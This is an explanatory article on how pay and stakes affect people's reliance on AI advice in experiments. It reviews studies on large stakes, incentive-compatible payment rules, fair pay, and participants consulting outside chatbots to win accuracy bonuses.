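Hypothetical stakes bias answers more when one answer makes a better impression. People asked to divide money with a stranger gave away an average of 48 per cent when the money was hypothetical, but 28 per cent of a real $5 and 23 per cent of a real $11. In another study, 31 per cent of people said they would buy a product and 9 per cent bought it. Answers to a question such as "Would you let an AI system decide on your surgery?" may be equally unreliable, though none of these experiments involved AI.

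### A month's income for a right answer

*Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of how very large stakes affect judgement. The researchers recruited 1,236 students at the University of Nairobi, where they could afford to offer sums that were large by local standards. Students first answered two questions for flat pay, without knowing that a bonus would follow. They then answered two questions of a different kind for a bonus of either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130). The larger bonus was 108 per cent of the median student's monthly income. One of the two answers, chosen at random, determined whether a student received the bonus.

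The questions came from four well-known tests of reasoning:

- Base rates: 1 per cent of women have breast cancer, and a test detects 80 per cent of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6 per cent of healthy women. How likely is cancer after a positive result? The answer is about 8 per cent, but most people give a much higher figure.
- Card selection: which of four cards must you turn over to find out whether a rule such as "every even-numbered card is green on the back" is true?
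- Cognitive reflection: a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people say 10, but the answer is 5.
- Anchoring: students compared an unknown quantity with an arbitrary number derived from their phone number and year of birth, and then estimated the quantity.

The base-rate and card questions also came in more intuitive versions. The base-rate version used counts of women instead of percentages, and the card version was about under-age drinkers in a bar. The table compares the two bonuses. Its last column gives the largest improvement compatible with the data at the 95 per cent confidence level.

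| Task | Extra time with the larger bonus | Right answers with the smaller bonus | Change with the larger bonus | Largest plausible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive reflection | 35% | 38% | +9.9 points | 18 points |
| Base rates, abstract | 47% | 11% | −2.7 points | 4 points |
| Base rates, intuitive | 52% | 25% | +7.5 points | 18 points |
| Cards, abstract | 30% | 19% | −4.8 points | 3 points |
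| Cards, intuitive | 28% | 59% | +2.8 points | 14 points |

Only the gain in cognitive reflection was statistically significant. In the anchoring task, students took 24 per cent longer on each question, but their answers stayed just as close to the arbitrary number. An earlier study in Camerer and Hogarth's review found less anchoring among paid participants, so pay may reduce anchoring in some tasks but not others.

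The null results are probably not due to students overlooking the bonus or doubting that they would get it. They worked longer when it was offered, two-thirds later remembered the exact amount, and the results were similar among those who did. But an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. Enke and colleagues conclude that most of these problems require looking at them in the right way, which effort does not easily provide. The bat-and-ball question is different because its tempting answer is easy to disprove. If the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110 and the two together 120, rather than the 110 stated in the question.

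This is strong evidence about the two abstract tasks, where even a modest improvement is implausible. It is weaker evidence about the intuitive versions, where the gain could be as large as in cognitive reflection. Flat pay and the smaller bonus produced almost the same response times and similar error rates, but flat pay always came first, so this comparison was not randomised. The results still surprised the 68 researchers and students who had forecast them. They expected performance to improve by about a quarter with the smaller bonus and by another quarter with the larger one.

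### When large rewards do harm

*Large Stakes and Big Mistakes* (Ariely, Gneezy and colleagues, 2009) found that very high pay can make people perform worse. In one experiment, 87 residents of a rural town in India played six games of memory, creativity or motor skill, such as repeating a sequence of lights or steering a ball through a labyrinth. A very good result in a game earned 4, 40 or 400 rupees, depending on the group. The largest payment for a single game was close to what an average person in rural India spent in a month.

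Players offered 4 rupees reached the top level in 26 per cent of games, those offered 40 rupees in 22 per cent and those offered 400 rupees in 6 per cent. High pay also worsened results in games that mainly require concentration, where Ariely and colleagues had expected it to do less harm. In a second experiment, high pay harmed performance in a task that required thought but not in one that required only physical effort. Psychologists call this drop in performance choking under pressure. Too much arousal may narrow people's attention, or the thought of the money may distract them.

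The stakes in Nairobi were similar relative to income, yet performance did not fall significantly. The Indian participants played one at a time, and many of the games tested speed or coordination. The students in Nairobi answered at a computer and had more time than they needed. The Indian groups also had only about 29 people each, so the size of the decline is uncertain.

Other researchers have not always found this effect. Two later experiments, on arithmetic and golf putting, put participants under pressure by offering them money and pretending to record them, but the expected drop in performance did not occur. The rewards were not comparable to a month's income, so these experiments don't refute the Indian result. In another experiment, high rewards improved average performance when workers had chosen the task or practised it. Most professionals who use an AI system would also have chosen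 or practised the tasks they use it for.

### Which findings apply to AI advice

The table groups the findings by what higher pay changed. None of these experiments included AI advice, so the last column is a judgement about which reliance tasks are similar.

| What higher pay changed | Example | Similar reliance task |
|---|---|---|
| Effort but not accuracy | Abstract base-rate and card problems | Lay people diagnosing dengue |
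| Accuracy | Recalling a list; the bat-and-ball question | Mazes in which a wrong path visibly crosses a wall |
| The spread of answers | Valuing a ticket | Estimating the number of people in a photograph |
| The preference expressed | Lotteries, sharing money, buying products | Choosing how much risk to take with an AI's investment advice |
| Performance, for the worse | Games for a month's spending money | Advice under time pressure with someone watching |

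Most reliance tasks have a right answer, so they resemble the judgement tasks more than the lotteries. If a right answer earns a fixed sum and a wrong one earns nothing, cautious and bold people should both choose the answer more likely to be right. Risk aversion matters when some mistakes cost more than others. An investor with real savings at stake may reject an AI's advice to buy shares and accept its advice to hold cash, even if their trust in the AI hasn't changed.

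In tasks with a right answer, higher pay should help most when participants can easily check the AI's answer, as they can check the price of the ball in the bat-and-ball problem. It should help least when they lack the necessary knowledge, as in the abstract base-rate problem.

But people with AI advice can follow a system that can solve the problem, an option the students in Nairobi lacked. To use that option, people have to realise that they need help, and the students mostly did not seem to. Their average confidence on the base-rate problems was 5.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, although most of them got these problems wrong. Confidence rose little, if at all, with the larger bonus.

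## Writing a payment rule for a reliance experiment

Experiments without AI suggest that pay improves answers mainly when participants can become more accurate by trying harder. When participants receive AI advice, the payment rule also determines whether they earn more by solving cases themselves, checking the advice, or finding ways around the rule. A researcher has to choose what to reward, how to convert answers into money, how much to offer, and how to explain the rule to participants.

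### What to reward

Most bonuses reward correct final answers, whether participants worked them out or took them from the AI. This suits most experiments, because people who use AI at work usually need the right answer and don't mind where it came from. It also lets participants choose how much to rely on the AI. But if the AI is more accurate than they are and they can't check its advice, they earn most by always following it, and the experiment measures little except whether they realised this.

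Paying more for correct answers when the AI is wrong can give participants a reason to reject advice they believe. Suppose a correct diagnosis earns 5 cents if the AI is also right and 20 cents if it is wrong. The AI suggests influenza, and a participant thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that this is correct. Answering "influenza" earns 3.75 cents on average, while answering "cold" earns 5 cents. Kaur and colleagues considered a bonus of this kind for an experiment on trip planning but decided against it because they would have been paying for appropriate reliance, the behaviour they wanted to measure.

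Researchers should also score answers by the same rule they use to pay participants, as Hullman and colleagues recommend in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024), an earlier version of their paper on decision experiments. If a researcher counts a missed case of dengue as ten times worse than a false alarm but pays 5 cents for every correct diagnosis, participants who respond sensibly to the payment will look careless.

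### A bonus for working without the AI

With the bonus that Holstein and colleagues proposed for correctly solving cases alone, here called θ, the acceptance threshold becomes:

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ × P_H − λ) / (γ + β)

The fraction is zero when θ = λ / P_H. The expected bonus then equals the cost of effort, and people should follow the AI only if it is at least as accurate as they are. For someone who is right 85 per cent of the time and whose effort costs 1 cent, the ideal bonus is about 1.2 cents. A larger bonus causes underreliance. With a 6-cent reward and a 3-cent bonus, this person would earn 6 cents by accepting a perfect AI's answer, but an average of 6.65 cents, net of effort, by solving the case alone.

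Holstein and colleagues tested the idea with 180 Prolific workers, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. Participants saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, then either accepted the suggestion or moved to a second screen, which no longer showed it, to choose among 16 kinds of object. The researchers chose ten images on which people usually did better than the AI, ten on which the AI did better, and ten on which the two did about equally well.

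| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a right answer by accepting | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Pay for a right answer by solving | 6p | 6p | 9p if the AI's confidence was low, otherwise 3p |
| Reliance (share of suggestions accepted) | 0.505 | 0.130 | 0.199 |
| Accuracy, all images | 0.643 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Accuracy where people beat the AI | 0.499 | 0.482 | 0.573 |
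| Accuracy where the AI beats people | 0.814 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Rate of "solving" but giving the AI's answer | 0.173 | 0.454 | 0.318 |

Both bonuses sharply reduced the share of suggestions that participants accepted. Some of this drop was only apparent, because participants could choose to solve an image themselves, enter the AI's answer and collect the bonus if it was right. Several wrote that they did this. Without a bonus, the rate of matching answers was 0.173, which shows that some matches were honest agreement, but the rate was more than twice as high with a bonus on every image. Researchers who use such a bonus should therefore compare participants' answers with the AI's as well as counting which button they press.

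The bonus on every image was also more generous than Holstein and colleagues intended. They estimated that solving an image would take 20 seconds, so someone who solved everything would finish 15 images in five minutes, get 7.5 right and earn 45p, the same as someone who accepted everything and got 15 of 30 right. But participants in this group completed an average of 27 images, so solving, or pretending to solve, paid much better than planned.

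The targeted bonus's effect on accuracy is uncertain. Holstein and colleagues report a significant improvement, but the overall gain was only one percentage point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people per group, a difference of that size would ordinarily give a t statistic of about 0.5. They report 5.04, which would normally require more than 6,000 people per group. The discrepancy seems to come from how their test weights participants. Even the gain of 7.4 points on images where people beat the AI, which is 0.25 standard deviations, would ordinarily be compatible with chance. The weighting also distorts the overall level of reliance, which is reported as 0.130, lower than the level for any of the three kinds of image (0.154, 0.177 and 0.297). The fall in reliance is still far too large to be due to chance.

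### Paying for honest probabilities

Some experiments ask for a percentage instead of a diagnosis, so that researchers can measure how far advice moves it. Paying participants in proportion to the probability they gave to the correct diagnosis encourages them to exaggerate. Suppose the maximum payment is $1, and a participant thinks there is a 70 per cent chance of influenza and a 30 per cent chance of a cold. If they report 70 per cent for influenza, they earn 70 cents if the patient has influenza and 30 cents if it is a cold, which is 58 cents on average. If they report 100 per cent, they earn $1 or nothing, which is 70 cents on average.

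The quadratic rule, also called the Brier rule, avoids this. If the participant reports probability q, it pays 1 − (1 − q)² dollars if the patient has influenza and 1 − q² dollars if not. For a participant whose true belief is p, the average payment is:

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − q²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when q = p, so participants earn most by reporting what they believe. But the incentive is weak. A report that is 10 points off costs a participant 0.1² dollars, or one cent, and one that is 20 points off costs 4 cents. Participants therefore have little reason to spend half a minute making an estimate slightly more precise.

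The rule also works as intended only if participants care solely about their average earnings. A report of 50 per cent earns 75 cents whatever happens, so cautious people may move their reports towards it. In a reliance experiment, they would then seem reluctant to follow confident advice. Economists therefore often use the same formula to set a participant's chance of winning a fixed prize. Someone who wants the best chance of winning should then report honestly, however cautious they are.

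Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, found that this method can fail too. They told students the probability that a computer had chosen a red urn rather than a blue one, and asked them to report that probability for a chance of winning $8. When the true probability is 80 per cent, an honest report gives an 84 per cent chance of winning and a report of 70 per cent gives an 83 per cent chance. Students who saw the winning chances for each possible report gave more false answers than students who did not, and their errors tended towards 50 per cent. In *Belief Elicitation* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the error rate with full information was above 40 per cent, and only 15 per cent of participants were consistently truthful. The displayed chances may mislead participants. Moving from 80 to 70 raises the chance of winning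 by 15 points if the urn is blue and lowers it by only 5 if it is red, which looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely.

A *Replication Report* that reanalysed the same data confirmed the bias. But Healy and Kagel found very few false reports on easy questions, and when they repeated the experiment by Danz and colleagues, the results depended on the screen design. For online participants, it may be better not to use such a rule at all. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two complex payment rules with simply asking people, according to *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, a summary by their research centre. The complex rules took longer and did not make reports more accurate, and paying with chances of a prize led to larger errors.

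Distinguishing decisions from probabilities mostly resolves the apparent conflict between these findings and Hullman and colleagues' advice to tell participants how researchers will score their answers. Participants deciding whether to diagnose influenza or say "I don't know" need to know the amounts at stake, because the best choice depends on them. When participants report a probability, the best answer is the honest one whatever the size of the prize, so researchers need only tell them this and offer the formula to anyone who wants it.

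### Converting answers into pay

If participants can decline to answer, the payment rule determines how sure they should be before they answer. Suppose a right answer earns a, a wrong one costs b, and "I don't know" earns nothing. With a probability p of being right, answering is worth p × a − (1 − p) × b on average. This is positive only if:

p > b / (a + b)

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro paid 10 cents for a right answer and deducted 10 cents for a wrong one, so participants should have answered whenever they were more than 50 per cent sure. If the penalty is nine times the reward, they should answer only when they are more than 90 per cent sure. Multiplying both amounts by ten raises the stakes without changing the threshold. Raising only the penalty also raises the threshold, so an experiment that does this cannot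 isolate the effect of higher stakes.

Penalties are limited in practice because researchers can hardly collect debts from crowd workers. Six wrong answers in this experiment would have cost 60 cents, more than the base pay of 30 pence. If a researcher stops deductions at zero, participants who expect to reach zero no longer lose anything by guessing. It is safer to give everyone a starting bonus large enough to cover all possible deductions, so that the base pay stays untouched.

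When participants must answer every case, payment rules with the same budget can create very different incentives. The next table assumes 20 cases with two possible answers and a maximum bonus of $1. A participant who copies the AI is right 70 per cent of the time, and one who checks its advice is right 85 per cent. The figures are average bonuses in cents and do not account for effort.

| Payment rule | Copying | Checking | Gain from checking |
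|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents per right answer | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| $1 if one randomly chosen answer is right | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| $1 at the start, minus 5 cents per wrong answer | 70 | 85 | 15 |
| 10 cents for each right answer beyond the tenth | 40 | 70 | 30 |
| $1 for at least 10 right answers | 98 | 100 | 2 |
| $1 for at least 14 right answers | 61 | 98 | 37 |

A fixed sum per right answer is the easiest rule to explain, but it spends half the budget on answers that participants could have got right by guessing. Paying only for right answers beyond the tenth doubles the incentive to check, but people who find the task hard may earn nothing and give up.

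A threshold can be a stronger incentive or almost none, depending on where it is set. The threshold of 14 matches the "above 65 per cent" rule in one of the studies reviewed by Kaur and colleagues. It works well in the table because a participant who copies the AI may be unlucky and fall short. But researchers often fix the AI's accuracy in advance. If the AI is right in exactly 14 of the 20 cases, everyone who copies it wins the dollar and has no reason to check its answers. The threshold should therefore be higher than the AI's score.

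For numerical estimates, researchers can reduce the payment as the error grows. Kaur and colleagues quote a study in which participants earned 50 cents for a forecast within five percentiles of the right value and 10 cents less for each further five percentiles. This rule is easier to understand than a quadratic formula, but participants earn nothing extra for reducing their error within the same five-percentile band.

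Paying for one randomly chosen answer lets researchers advertise a larger prize, but $1 for one case in 20 is still worth only 5 cents per case on average. Random payment is also useful in the judge-advisor design, where participants answer once before seeing the AI's answer and again afterward. If only final answers count, participants may give careless first answers, switch to the AI's answer when they see it and appear very willing to take advice. If both answers count, cautious participants may give a different answer each time to be sure of earning something. If the researcher pays for one of the two at random, participants have the best chance of winning when they give their best answer both times.

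Tournaments, such as the 50-cent prize that Bogert and colleagues offered to the most accurate fifth, are less suitable. Participants can't tell what a correct answer is worth, because that depends on how everyone else scores. Also, everyone who copies the same AI on the same cases gets the same score. To finish ahead of them, a participant has to reject some advice, even if the AI is more likely to be right. A tournament may therefore cause underreliance, although this is a deduction and not an experimental finding.

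Starting with $1 and losing 5 cents for each mistake pays the same as earning 5 cents for each right answer, but may have more effect on people who dislike losses. Kaur and colleagues suggest deducting money this way but warn that heavy penalties may discourage people from taking part. If more people leave the group that faces losses, those who remain may already have been more careful or confident than the other group before the experiment.

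### How much to offer

The size of the bonus should depend on how long a check takes and how much it improves accuracy. Suppose participants earn 5 cents for each right answer, and a 30-second check raises their chance of being right from 70 to 85 per cent. Each check then earns them an extra 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 cents on average, or 90 cents per hour of checking.

If participants' time is worth $12 an hour, 30 seconds costs them 10 cents. The bonus at which checking breaks even is:

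value of the time spent checking / gain in accuracy = 10 cents / 0.15 = 67 cents per right answer

For 20 cases, the maximum payment is more than $13 per participant. The formula assumes that money is the only reason to check, but some people will check for less because they enjoy the task or want to do it well.

A researcher who can't afford such a bonus can make checking faster. If a clearer display reduced the check to three seconds, the break-even bonus would be less than 7 cents. The researcher can also keep each case on the screen for a fixed time, so that participants can't finish sooner by skipping the check. Checking still takes mental effort, but it no longer takes time they could spend on other paid work. Both changes make the experiment less like a workplace where checking is slow and people are in a hurry.

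A pilot study can supply the figures for this calculation. One group answers with the AI's advice as usual, another must check every case, and the researcher compares the two groups' speed and accuracy. An experiment that varies the stakes should include one bonus well below the break-even point and one well above it.

### Explaining the rule and checking that participants noticed

Participants should know how much money they can gain or lose on each case. Holstein and colleagues showed any available bonus beside each image, but in points worth a tenth of a penny each, so participants had to convert the bonus to money themselves.

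Experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that reminding participants of the payment rule may help. In the first experiment, the researchers explained the gains and losses once, at the start. People without AI advice said "I don't know" to 21 per cent of questions when money was at stake and 17 per cent when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second, the researchers repeated the rule at every question, and the figures were 41 and 32 per cent. Among people with access to AI advice, the figure was 2 per cent with money at stake and 1 per cent without in the first experiment, and 8 and 2 per cent in the second. But in the second experiment the researchers also stopped asking participants how confident they were. Asking this may have encouraged guessing in the first experiment, so the reminders may not explain why the results differed.

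A reminder about pay also hints that the researcher is watching for mistakes. Participants on flat pay should therefore see a reminder of the same length that their pay does not depend on their answers. Otherwise nobody can tell whether the money or the hint made people more careful.

Asking participants to calculate a payment is a good way to test whether they understand the rule. In *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with personalised AI assistants, participants had to work out how much two fictitious people, Alice and Bob, would pay after making certain bids. To test understanding of a bonus rule, researchers could ask, "Alice gets 12 cases right and 8 wrong. How much does she earn?"

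Holstein and colleagues excluded people who failed their comprehension test twice. Such exclusions can bias a comparison if one group's payment rule is harder to understand, because the test then removes more people from that group, and those who remain may also be better at the task. Researchers can avoid this by testing everyone on all the rules before assigning them to groups, or by also reporting results that include everyone.

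After the task, participants should state from memory how much right and wrong answers earned and whether they expected to receive the money. Their answers help explain a null result. If they remember the bonus, it may have been too small or the task too hard, but if they don't, the experiment did not really test the bonus.

### Letting participants choose or name a price

Payment can also show whether people would rather trust an AI or themselves. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let participants choose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or on those of a statistical model. A bad choice can lower their bonus, unlike an answer on a questionnaire. The choice doesn't show how strong the preference is, though, and if choosing the model lets people skip the task, they may choose it out of laziness rather than trust. Everyone should therefore make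 their own forecasts whichever option they choose.

Researchers can measure the strength of a preference by asking people to name a price. In the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, a participant bids the most they would pay, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than the bid, the participant buys at that price. Otherwise, they buy nothing. Suppose access to an AI tool is worth 25 cents to someone. If they bid 35 and the price is 30, they pay 5 cents too much. If they bid 15 and the price is 20, they miss a gain of 5 cents. Bidding 25 avoids both mistakes.

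*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) used this method with 577 participants. Each participant watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five mistakes. They then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a 50-cent reward if it produced the right diagram. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents, respectively.

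If participants cared only about average earnings, these bids would imply expected success rates of 54, 48 and 42 per cent, while the tool had succeeded 90, 70 and 50 per cent of the time. Participants bid less after seeing more mistakes, but the implied rates fell much less than the actual ones. They may have doubted their own ability to write instructions for the tool, disliked the risk of losing money, or preferred bids near the middle. Comparing bids between groups is therefore safer than treating a bid as an exact measure of trust.

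The method is also hard to understand. *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method* (2023) cites work on its failure among inexperienced participants. *PRISM-X* therefore told participants in plain words that their bid couldn't affect the price and that it was best to bid their true maximum. *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), a study of privacy and AI shopping recommendations, also showed participants the chance of a successful purchase at each bid.

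The purchase must be real as well. In *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), participants bid for their preferred AI-written text from a $15 allowance, but the paper describes the bids as "hypothetical or weakly incentivized". Its finding that people would pay nothing extra for attractive text is therefore weak evidence. Charging for advice can also change how much people use it. In the investment game in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants' use of algorithmic advice fell by 21 per cent on the day it stopped being free, even though they set the price themselves.

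### Broken promises and fair pay

Johnson, like von Felten and colleagues, promised participants a bonus for accuracy and then paid it in full to everyone. One advantage of this approach is that nobody earns less because they found the task difficult or were assigned to a group with poor AI advice.

Promising an accuracy bonus and then paying everyone in full is still deception, even though participants gain from it. Experimental economists generally avoid deceiving participants because people who discover it may not believe the next researcher. Crowd workers have many chances to discover it. The 408 Prolific workers studied by Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, had made an average of about 1,750 submissions each. Someone who receives a full accuracy bonus after guessing half the answers may take the next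 bonus less seriously.

Researchers can reduce the problem by promising to pay "at least" the best half of participants, as in one study that Kaur and colleagues quote. This wording technically allows them to pay everyone, but participants still believe that they have to compete. It is more honest to pay as promised and guarantee enough base pay that someone who earns no bonus still receives a fair hourly wage.

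Experiments that vary the stakes may also be unfair, since people doing the same work can earn very different amounts by chance. Researchers can tell everyone in advance that a random draw will decide the size of the bonus. They could also offer each participant both bonuses at different times, but a small bonus may seem insulting after a large one. Equalising pay after the experiment avoids both problems, provided nobody expects it.

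### Outside AI as a way to win the bonus

A bonus also gives participants a reason to ask another AI system for the answers, which is a particular problem in an experiment on reliance. A participant who rejects the experiment's wrong advice and copies the right answer from ChatGPT appears to show good independent judgement, but has relied on a different AI.

Sehgal and colleagues provide the best evidence on how common this is. They matched records of 712,930 Prolific submissions from December 2022 to February 2026 with chat histories donated by 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. ChatGPT had helped with 1 per cent of the submissions, and 5 per cent of the workers accounted for 64 per cent of these. ChatGPT helped more often in better-paid studies, which is consistent with people cheating more when more money is at stake, but the researchers did not vary the pay or examine accuracy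 bonuses. They also had chat histories only from ChatGPT, and three-quarters of the workers used other chatbots too.

The rate of AI use depends heavily on the platform and the task. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and looked for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected AI use by fewer than 10 per cent of participants on Prolific but more than 80 per cent on Mechanical Turk. They found no sign of it among 50 Prolific workers whom they asked not to use AI, though with such small groups the improvement could be due to chance. Everyone received a fixed payment, so the survey did not test the effect of a bonus.

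Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants who rejected the AI's advice looked for the answer elsewhere. They chose questions about details in films that their own AI tool nearly always got wrong, but more advanced models often answered most of them correctly. Better-paid participants could therefore have become more accurate by asking one of those models. This is less likely because, in two of the three experiments with pay for accuracy, the payment did not make participants who received no AI advice more accurate.

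A group without AI advice at each level of pay is therefore a useful check. If a bonus greatly improves this group's accuracy on questions that effort alone should not help with, participants are probably getting outside help. Researchers can also choose tasks that are hard to copy into a chatbot, limit the time per case, and record when participants paste text or leave the page. Blocking copy and paste is less certain to help, since Xu and Malkin found that it lowered the quality of answers on Mechanical Turk.

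Refusing to pay suspected cheats risks punishing honest workers. In the survey reported in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had noticed AI-written answers, most often because of the writing style, and 39 per cent of those 44 had rejected submissions. An honest worker with a similar style could lose the payment and also access to future work, because some studies require a high approval rate. Xu and Malkin, for example, admitted only people with a rate above 98 per cent. However, a ban without consequences may not deter anyone. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which workers had used ChatGPT despite a clear ban and researchers had then decided whether to pay. All 60 were paid. A fair compromise is to pay the base rate to everyone who completes the task and state in advance what evidence of outside AI use would disqualify a worker from the bonus.

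### A checklist

Kaur and colleagues turned their review into a five-step guide called the Incentive-Tuning Framework. They have not tested whether it leads to better experiments, but it covers decisions that many papers leave unexplained. They also provide a template for reporting the results of these decisions, including the average and median amounts that participants actually received. Adapted to reliance, the steps are:

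1. Purpose: decide which behaviour the payment should encourage, such as careful checking, and make sure that it isn't the behaviour you want to measure. Treat fair pay as a purpose in its own right.
2. Base pay: time the task in a pilot study, including any checking you hope for, and set a fair rate for that time. Take into account the difficulty of the task and any expertise it requires.
3. Bonus: choose the maximum amount, the kind of performance to reward and the rule that converts performance into money. Calculate what someone would earn by copying all the advice, ignoring all of it or guessing.
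4. Feedback: ask participants whether the pay was fair, whether the bonus motivated them and what they thought it rewarded. Do this in the pilot study as well as in the main experiment.
5. Reflection: report whether the payment had the intended effect, any ways in which participants exploited it, and how it may have influenced the results.

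## Paying people to catch wrong AI advice

As Holstein and colleagues point out, researchers have barely studied how incentives affect decisions made with AI advice, and the few existing experiments have produced conflicting results on whether higher pay helps people catch wrong advice.

Catching wrong advice means rejecting it while still following right advice. Suppose a group follows 80 per cent of both right and wrong advice at low pay, and 60 per cent of both at high pay. Overreliance has fallen, but the group is no better at spotting mistakes and now rejects more right advice. Researchers need separate results for right and wrong advice to distinguish a general drop in reliance from better detection of mistakes.

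### Tasks in which people can spot the mistake

The fourth maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues is the simplest test of the effect of money alone. All 114 Prolific workers solved the largest mazes with an AI that suggested an exit, and half of the workers also saw the AI's path highlighted. Each worker did half of the mazes for 1 cent per right answer and the other half for 50 cents, in random order. They got feedback during practice but not during the test.

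Workers overrelied less at 50 cents than at 1 cent. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.41 to 1.46, apparently in log-odds. On that scale, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at 1 cent would accept about 28 per cent of them at 50 cents. Highlighting the path made mistakes easier to see and had a much larger effect of 2.47, which would lower the same person's rate from 50 to about 8 per cent.

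At the higher rate of 50 cents per maze, some checking was worthwhile. The AI was wrong in about 4 of the 16 mazes, so someone who caught every mistake would earn an extra 0.25 × 50 = 12.5 cents per maze on average. If their time is worth $12 an hour, that is worth about 38 seconds of checking per maze, compared with less than a second at 1 cent per maze.

The main weakness is that each worker saw only about two mazes with wrong advice at each bonus rate. Workers also experienced both rates, and no group worked without a bonus, so 50 cents may have made them more careful, or 1 cent may have seemed insulting by comparison and made them careless. The estimate combines workers who saw the highlighted path with those who did not, so it doesn't show whether the money encouraged them to check the path or to solve the maze themselves. It also covers only wrong suggestions, so workers may also have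 accepted fewer right ones. A drop in random clicking is unlikely to explain the result, because with four exits, someone who clicks at random picks the AI's wrong exit only a quarter of the time.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, reported results for both right and wrong advice, but they varied feedback along with pay. In their experiment on incentives, 450 Prolific workers answered seven questions like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. On six questions, participants could consult a version of ChatGPT, which randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting one, with a short explanation. They had no AI on the other question. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every question whether their answer was right. The other group received neither bonuses nor feedback.

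| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected, if consulted | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| Right advice followed, if consulted | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers without AI | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Workers with the bonus and feedback rejected wrong advice twice as often and followed right advice slightly more often, so they had not just become suspicious of the AI. But they also improved by 22 percentage points on the question without AI, more than with either kind of advice. Workers who consulted the AI at most once improved by 20 points. Much of the gain therefore came from getting better at the questions themselves.

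Wrong advice lowered accuracy at least as much with the bonus and feedback as without them. Compared with working without AI, accuracy fell by 12 points without them (from 42.4 to 30.7 per cent) and by 19 points with them (from 64.2 to 45.5 per cent). The increase from 12 to 19 could be due to chance, because the figures without AI rest on a single question per person. Among workers who consulted the AI at least twice, the gap between accuracy with right advice and with wrong advice shrank only from 50 to 44 points with the bonus and feedback.

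The experiment cannot separate the effect of money from that of feedback, but feedback probably accounts for much of the improvement. After one or two questions, feedback shows workers that the AI makes mistakes and that the obvious answer is often wrong, which is most of what they need to know to solve such questions. In the Nairobi experiment by Enke and colleagues, a bonus of more than a month's income raised accuracy on similar questions by 10 points compared with a small bonus. It would be surprising if 20 cents and a lottery ticket alone had raised accuracy by 22 points, although the two groups of participants are hardly comparable.

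Another problem is that the rejection rates include only questions on which workers chose to consult the AI. If the bonus and feedback changed who consulted it, or on which questions, part of the rise from 20.0 to 42.3 per cent may reflect a different mix of people and questions. The accuracy figures avoid this problem because they cover all questions.

In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds per question. When these participants consulted wrong advice, they rejected it and found the right answer about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for participants with the bonus and feedback. Many jobs where mistakes have serious consequences also involve time pressure, so an improvement seen without a time limit may not carry over to them.

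### Advice that is nearly always wrong

In the film quiz by Marcoccia and colleagues, participants who didn't remember the film could rarely tell that the advice was wrong by thinking harder. The advice came from 18 stored answers, three for each of the six questions, and only about two of the 18 were right by the researchers' scoring key. Someone who copied all the advice would score about 11 per cent.

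The researchers ran three experiments that varied the stakes, with 812, 843 and 853 participants. In each, some people had access to AI advice and others did not. Within both groups, some had nothing at stake, while others gained or lost 10 cents for each answer. The table lists the result without stakes first, then the result with stakes.

| | Rule explained once | Rule repeated at every question | Rule repeated, advice shown automatically |
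|---|---|---|---|
| Advice requests, out of six | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Not applicable |
| Right answers with AI | 10.0% → 17.3% | 10.5% → 16.0% | 7.2% → 14.3% |
| Right answers without AI | 27.6% → 33.4% | 27.8% → 26.9% | 27.1% → 27.1% |
| "I don't know" with AI | 1.4% → 1.8% | 1.7% → 7.8% | 1.2% → 7.1% |
| "I don't know" without AI | 17.3% → 21.1% | 31.7% → 40.7% | 34.5% → 39.3% |

With stakes, participants requested less advice and gave more right answers. The third experiment is particularly useful because participants could not avoid seeing the advice. They still became more accurate when money was at stake, so they must have overridden more of what they saw. In the second and third experiments, the stakes improved accuracy only for people with AI advice, as one would expect if they mainly stopped people from giving up answers they already knew. (One sentence in the paper has this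 the wrong way round, but its tables are clear.)

Reminding people of the rule at every question may have made them more willing to say "I don't know", but it did not increase the gain in accuracy, which was 7.3 points with a single explanation and 5.5 points with reminders. The stakes reduced requests for advice slightly more with reminders (0.74 per person) than with a single explanation (0.50), though this comparison is between separate experiments.

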